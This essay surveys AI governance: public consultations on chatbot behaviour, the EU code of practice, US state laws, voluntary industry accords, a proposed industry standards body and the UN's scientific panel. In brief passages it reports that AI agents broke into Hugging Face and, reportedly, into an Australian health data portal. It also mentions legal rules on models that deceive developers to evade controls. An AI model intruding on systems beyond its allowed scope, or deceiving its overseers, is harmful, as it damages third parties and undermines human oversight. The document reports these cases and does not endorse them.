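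The news may also change people's opinions, so a good design includes a control group that answers both questionnaires without deliberating. If support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among the participants and from 42% to 47% in the control group, the best estimate of the effect of deliberation is 10 points. This is a net figure, so it could mean that 10 in every 100 people came to support the rule, or that 25 did and 15 stopped. The method also depends on balanced briefing material, whereas the recruited groups in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate gathered their own material.

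Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held their first large public consultation in 2022, when more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 they brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. A majority in each country thought it acceptable for chatbots to use a person's past conversations and to behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. With fewer than 400 participants per country, national percentages could be off by about five points by chance alone. A second forum on AI the following year included people from India, Nigeria and South Africa.

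It is hard to trace any product decision to these forums, and Meta had not committed to basing any on them. In August 2025 journalists revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after the journalists asked about it. The 2023 participants had discussed the related question of how human a chatbot should seem, and they would probably have objected to this rule if they had been shown it.

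### How much power changed hands

Arnstein's ladder would put most of these exercises on the rung of consultation. Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale for AI, the Democracy Levels, which asks how much of a decision a company has handed over:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which starts the process when it likes and interprets the result |
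| L2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company rejects it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Produces a decision that the company cannot veto |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition is met, and binds the company |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues put both the public constitution and Meta's forums at L1. OpenAI's survey belongs there too, because the company chose among the amendments. OpenAI's ten grants hardly reach that level, since they tested methods and decided nothing. The Oversight Board has the most power, with its rulings on posts at L4, though its policy advice is at L1. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its power, and they point out that the board was never meant to be representative. The exercises that do try to resemble the public have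 no power over the decisions.

From 2009, Facebook promised a vote of all its users whenever a proposed policy change attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the voting system. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million voters. Less than 0.1% of users took part, and Facebook went ahead with its plans. The arrangement was L4 on paper, but the turnout rule made the vote advisory in practice. Drawing a sample of users avoids this problem, because a thousand people can represent a billion without mass turnout.

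### Market research or practice?

The Odyssean Institute says that OpenAI's programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". It argues that participants could only advise, and that the programme was unconnected to the decisions that mattered most, such as when to release a model or whether to sign a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, partly agrees. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he recalls that companies and governments saw many of the early efforts as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from real governance.

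Ovadya and colleagues reply that institutions have to learn how to do this. A company that bound itself to a badly informed or unrepresentative panel could do real damage, so it makes sense to test recruitment, briefing and voting while little is at stake. Several of these researchers work for organisations that develop or run such processes, and two worked at Meta, so they have an interest in seeing the processes used more. Their argument is still a good one, because before 2023 nobody knew whether a model trained on the public's principles would work properly, or whether a politically divided sample could agree on guidelines within two weeks.

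If the early exercises were practice, companies should by now be making firmer commitments, whereas if they were market research, companies should still be asking questions that help them sell products and keeping the final choice for themselves. More than three years after OpenAI announced its grants, none of the three companies has publicly moved a consultation on AI even to L2. This evidence supports the critics' account, at least as a description of what the companies have done. The methods are still useful, and a regulator or parliament could use them.

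Rose is more hopeful, because he thinks public anxiety about AI has made consultation a commercial necessity. He points to Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new ways for citizens to take part. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic unusually well, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from participation.

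### Questions that companies have not asked

Nearly all these consultations concerned a chatbot's behaviour, such as its tone, its opinions and what it should refuse to do. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI came closest to addressing the technology's dangers in 2023, when they asked about 1,000 Americans which AI risks worried them most. None of the consultations covered whether to release a particular model, how fast to develop the next one or what armed forces might do with it. Anthropic and the Defense Department also did not consult the public during their dispute over military use.

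Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. By these tests, the companies have mostly asked the wrong questions. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can often use another one, although this is harder when the chatbot is built into a phone or an employer's software. People exposed to attacks that a model makes possible cannot opt out. Ovadya and colleagues name the safety thresholds a model must meet before release as a suitable subject for such a handover.

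Companies have a good reason to keep such questions out of public consultations. A thousand people cannot examine evidence about unpatched security flaws without a serious risk of a leak, and few of them could judge it. But they could decide in advance how much risk would be acceptable for what benefit, and a smaller expert body could then determine whether a model met that standard.

Most of the newer exercises that Rose describes were not set up by a single company. They include panels in Utah, a Californian state programme and a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington. Stanford's forums have grown into a joint effort by several companies to ask people in different countries how AI products should work. Rose does not credit any of these exercises with changing a company's model or release date. The local assemblies may have more success with governments, which can pass their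 recommendations into law.

A company could easily answer the charge that its surveys are market research by publishing, before the next one, the grounds on which it would reject a result and promising to carry out all other results. That would be enough for L2. OpenAI could still have refused the tailored political messages if it had listed mass persuasion among those grounds.

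## Rules for frontier AI developers: who writes them and who enforces them

A statute legally binds AI companies, unlike the results of their own public consultations. Writing one is difficult because most people who know how frontier models work are employees of the companies it would bind. The European Union, several American states and the companies themselves have tried different ways to address this problem.

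### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning those large enough to affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act left the details to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office chose thirteen outside experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on how companies govern themselves. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and the creative industries joined the first meeting in September 2024.

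Participants did not all have the same access to the chairs. Model developers had their own workshops with them, while most other participants sent written comments and asked questions at large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained about this in April 2025. The chairs needed to learn how developers test their models, and only the developers knew. But the developers could also use the workshops to argue against measures they disliked.

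The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders quit the drafting process that month because it thought the draft did too little about threats to reliable information. The final version, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also tells developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which restores part of what campaigners had lost in the third draft.

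Signatories must also let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

Companies complained that the code asked too much. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow AI in Europe, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral accepted the whole code. The developers did not get everything they wanted, though complaints from both sides do not prove that the chairs struck the right balance.

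Signing is optional, but the duties in the Act are mandatory, so Meta has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum is $2.1 billion. These powers make the Commission a forum in Bovens's full sense. They are only a few months old, so it is too early to say how willingly the Commission will use them against American companies when the US president objects to European rules on technology.

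### State laws in America

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and state legislatures have acted in its place. They identify frontier models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | EU Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as a rule | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers as in California |
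| Disclosure | Full safety reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed | Public safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Public safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Code forbids retaliation | New protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | No new protection |
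| Independent check | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | None required | None required |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring independent audits.

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The duty to publish probably matters more than the fine, because prosecutors and shareholders can hold a company to the safeguards it has publicly described. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled people about its safeguards.

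The reporting duty is narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, and the break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, so a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI did not have to report it.

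California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have to rely on older, more general laws.

These laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulations, which he said would create a patchwork of rules, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The rules in California and New York are so alike that a developer could follow both with little extra work, though the complaint about a patchwork is fair in principle.

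### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a 308-word voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", give an internal team the power to apply them, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

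On 3 December, government officials and company representatives agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

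The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, thinks the accord may bind companies more than it appears to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish a company for deceiving customers, so it might act against one that publicly promised an audit and never held it. The FTC could enforce promises with dates this way, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has joined the president's task force on AI while his agency investigates several of the signatories. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that this lets the administration approve the self-regulation it likes and threaten companies that slow down.

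Each company chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. The Cato Institute considers the lack of licensing an advantage because licensing can become slow and rigid. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a drawback to letting companies choose their auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the system for a random half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

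AI companies could copy the lottery and the central fund fairly easily. Rechecking would be harder. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but it may reasonably disagree with the first team about whether an AI company's controls are adequate. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

More voluntary promises followed in the autumn. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that nobody has explained how the commitment will be enforced. In December, King Charles launched a set of principles at Buckingham Palace with industry support. The National's *King Charles leads push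 against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape regulation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei had made a more specific offer on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common safety standards among the leading developers, and cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei promised the evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it.

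With such access, an overseer would not have to rely on what the company chose to show it. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have learned of the warning signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But an embedded evaluator who has no right to publish and no regulator to report to can only tell the company's managers about a problem and cannot make them stop it.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that the companies had not settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Most of the likely candidates, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small nonprofits. OpenAI had meanwhile dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that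 it was finalising contracts with evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute shows that the contracts should state what staff may tell an evaluator, because staff who have to guess will say less.

### A private authority modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They were discussing one before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had not announced a launch by early December.

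*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller summary of that report, lists SAFA's planned tasks, which are to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' existing safety promises require, and accredit auditors. SAFA's organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. They had considered former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Paul Christiano, among others, for senior posts, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Christiano advised SAFA while he remained a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, he would help set standards for a company he also oversees.

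The companies took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break them, and it lives on their fees. It is private, but it works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
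| Membership | Compulsory for firms that deal with the public | Terms undecided |
| New rules | SEC publishes them for comment and can reject most of them | No public body has a say |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Oversight of the authority | SEC can inspect it and remove its directors | No public body has this role |

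The SEC has had to use these powers. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's but on a smaller scale. At the time, dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost $250 to the gap, when competition might have reduced the loss to $125.

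In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its own members and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. If SAFA went easy on its founders in the same way, no public agency would have the job of finding out.

Oversight can fail even with a public regulator. FINRA and the SEC both missed the enormous fraud that Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the NASD's board, ran for many years. But courts take the SEC's role seriously. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body should not exercise that much public power alone.

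Other industries have tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental record, but at first faced no real penalty if they did not. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. Perhaps the companies that joined were those that most needed good publicity, so the programme may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

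Nuclear power is a better precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade each plant and report to the companies' chief executives. The companies knew that one badly run plant could get all of their plants closed. Even so, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The plant's managers lost their jobs only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

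AI companies share some of that fear, since a disaster at one of them would bring strict laws for all. This could make SAFA useful for things its members already want, such as a common format for incident reports. But that fear is unlikely to be enough when SAFA needs to tell a member to hold back a profitable model. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan sets out no enforcement powers. A company that dislikes a decision could presumably leave.

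### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and smaller rivals

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a body that would test the most powerful models before release. His version had a stronger foundation because the US government would back it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his argument that most of the money should come from industry, because the body would need first-rate researchers and large amounts of computing. Industry funding is a good answer to the problem of expertise, since a government agency paying ordinary salaries would struggle to hire people who can question a frontier developer's engineers.

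The White House considered a partnership of this kind and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both publicly opposed new rules, and Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The case for Hassabis's plan therefore does not apply to SAFA, which would still be funded by the industry but without the government's backing.

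Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. He is partly right, because a company whose chatbot harms its customers will lose them. But the argument fails for harm to outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, could not put pressure on OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. A better argument for his side is that a single standard may be wrong, in which case every developer would make the same mistake by following it.

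Smaller companies fear instead that large developers will use regulation to protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Ferguson of the FTC has said that asking for regulation together with an exemption from competition law looks like "moat digging", which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) explains as protecting the position of companies already at the frontier. Both describe the kind of capture that Stigler expected. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, likewise argues that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it.

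Fixed costs explain much of the worry. If the tests for one model cost $20 million, that is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company earning $70 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. SAFA's organisers apparently plan to leave Meta and most open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, and to include others only when their models become capable enough. That would spare small companies for now, but SAFA would set the capability threshold, and its three founders would have an interest in where it is set. The California and New York laws avoid part of this problem by placing their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

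The companies also probably do not need an exemption from competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former officials who say that firms may already work together on genuine safety problems. Under official guidance in place since 2014, companies can normally share technical information about cyber threats. The guidance does not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Competition law exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to sell less, or later, though in this case such an agreement might make the public safer. A government should therefore decide whether to allow one, since it can also withdraw its permission.

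### What polls can tell a rule-maker

None of these bodies reserves a seat for members of the public, so people's views reach them mainly through polls, elections and the press. Polls in 2026 showed strong support for caution. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

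Critics of such figures say that people have hardly thought about AI policy and answer only because someone asked. A study published in 1980 by George Bishop and colleagues is good evidence that this happens. They asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer "no opinion" as an option.

The wording of a question can also change poll results a lot. In 1940 an American pollster asked one group whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. When it asked a similar group whether the country should "forbid" them, only 46% said yes, although the two answers amount to the same policy. The 16-point difference is far larger than the sampling error of about three points for a sample of 1,000.

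The Wall Street Journal's poll found that 63% of respondents wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Someone who only objects to a data centre near their home might well say yes to that, and so might someone who fears human extinction. A legislator could not tell from this result which of the two to satisfy.

The Quinnipiac result is harder to dismiss because the question mentioned a downside. In spring 2025, Gallup gave 3,128 American adults an even clearer choice between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Even if changing a few words moved that result by 16 points, a large majority would still choose the rules.

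Polls therefore give a reasonable idea of whether the public would trade speed for safety, but they are little help in deciding whether an incident report should be due in 72 hours or 15 days. Altman told Politico in October that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Even if he is right about the benefits, a chief executive has no more expertise than Gallup's respondents in deciding which risks other people should accept. If officials doubt that people would give the same answers after reflection, they could commission a deliberative poll.

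### Money and votes in November 2026

Elections give opinion more force. They also give companies a chance to influence who writes the rules, and AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the argument in the 2026 congressional elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main groups:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
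|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, mostly reflects its choice of candidates, since many held safe seats and would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and included the cryptocurrency industry's spending. The side that Leading the Future and the cryptocurrency groups backed lost nine of the twelve races that had a result by the next morning.

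The most surprising defeat was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two committees linked to the AI industry had spent $4.8 million on her campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat sitting Republicans by opposing data centres.

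*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, who won control of Congress, but they did well almost everywhere and had other issues in their favour. In exit polls reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. However, people are not very good at explaining why they voted as they did, and a dislike of data centres is little guide to how a developer should test a model.

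Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks the spending against Bores was meant to frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. It may have done so, but election results don't show which politicians kept quiet for that reason.

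The industry also does not need to win many races to block a federal law. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it, and the president can veto whatever passes. Supporters of a new law have to succeed at every one of these stages, so opponents need to win at only one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes. Strong public support for regulation can therefore last for years without producing a federal law. Europe's legislators have already passed a law, and in November the Australian government promised binding rules and a new regulator, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

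### The companies' own staff

Employees can put pressure on a developer without waiting for Congress. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff joined calls for slower development. They know far more about the models than most voters do, and many of them would lose money if their employers slowed down, which makes the request more credible. But they were self-selected, like the people who filled in the "GM Nation?" forms, and nobody outside the companies chose them as representatives.

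An employer can ignore a letter from its staff. Staff have more influence when the company fears losing them, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. This year Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees protested about its campaign against Bores. The donation would have exceeded what the group spent on defeating Bores, and no regulator could have blocked it.

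## The United Nations and the countries without a frontier developer

American voters, legislators and employees have some ways to put pressure on a frontier developer, but most of the people its models will affect have none. A new body of scientists at the United Nations (UN), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

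More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Even if every American were among them, about two-thirds of the users would live elsewhere. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and another 17% live in China, where citizens cannot vote their national leaders out.

Few governments have had much part in writing international rules either. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration from a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Even Japan, which joined all seven, has no say in what an American company trains. But countries outside these initiatives may also get products that suit them badly. The Panel finds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English,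 and that safeguards might miss, for example, a mobile money scam in East Africa.

### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

The General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, created the Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

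The resolution also requires "balanced geographic representation". The founding paragraph of a June draft from the United Nations (2025) did not mention this, and negotiators added it in the next version. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, says that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The 40 who were successful come from 37 countries:

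| Region | Members | Share of members | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Asia, including Turkey | 12 | 30% | 59% |
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 30% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 8% | 5% |
| Oceania | 1 | 3% | 1% |

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000, each have one member on the Panel. A member's nationality is also a poor guide to where they work. Hoda Heidari, whom the Panel lists under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Joëlle Barral, listed under France, has led research at Google DeepMind. Members of a scientific panel need to understand the evidence, and these members serve in a personal capacity, so this is not a serious fault. But it means that countries should not treat the Panel as a substitute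 for having a say themselves.

The Panel has little power. Its annual summary report and shorter briefs may inform policy but not prescribe it. It works from existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to demand anything from developers. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for at most two days a year. Neither body can deal with military AI, and the Assembly may reconsider both in its session that starts in September 2027.

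### The American objection

In August 2025 the United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although at the same meeting it demanded one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it alone opposed. It later asked for a recorded vote on the 40 appointments, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

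The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Inquirer reports that the United States also would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it thought the selection of members had not been transparent.

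The charge of overreach is weak, because the Panel is not allowed to prescribe anything and so can hardly regulate an industry. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Officials cut 2,600 candidates to 40, and the Assembly then voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. As a remedy, Britain's representative sensibly suggested that the Panel publish its rules on evidence and on handling disagreement.

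### A report, then a summary

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that frontier developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. It also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Later that month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the world "can no longer say we did not know", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

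Governments discussed the report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution gave that meeting no decision to make and required its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, only to write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Panel's first full report is due the same year.

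Advice from scientists can lead to binding law. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later. But AI moves faster than most diplomacy. The Panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be 11 to 64 times longer in two years, so a treaty based on this summer's evidence might describe models that nobody used any more.

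### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to talk to its main competitor. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

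InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. According to the same article, Australia said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal there. Under Triolo's trigger, neither the US nor China would have to tell the other about that breach, which happened in neither country, and Australia is not part of the channel.

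In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. After Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The UN's two bodies may not address this subject. As VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, no written statement from the meeting includes the promise, so it rests on Bessent's account alone.

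China describes its AI talks with the US as an "important pathway" for governing AI but still wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His government tightened restrictions on selling AI chips to China on 16 November, within days of the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow.

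### Why small groups reach agreement more easily

Institutions in the United States and China produced 88% of last year's notable models, so an agreement between these two governments could cover most frontier development. It would also be much easier to reach than a global agreement. Suppose each government independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposed text. The chance that all of them accept it is 98% for two governments, about 70% for 35, and about 14% for 193. Real governments bargain and copy each other, but the arithmetic helps explain why universally accepted texts tend to require little.

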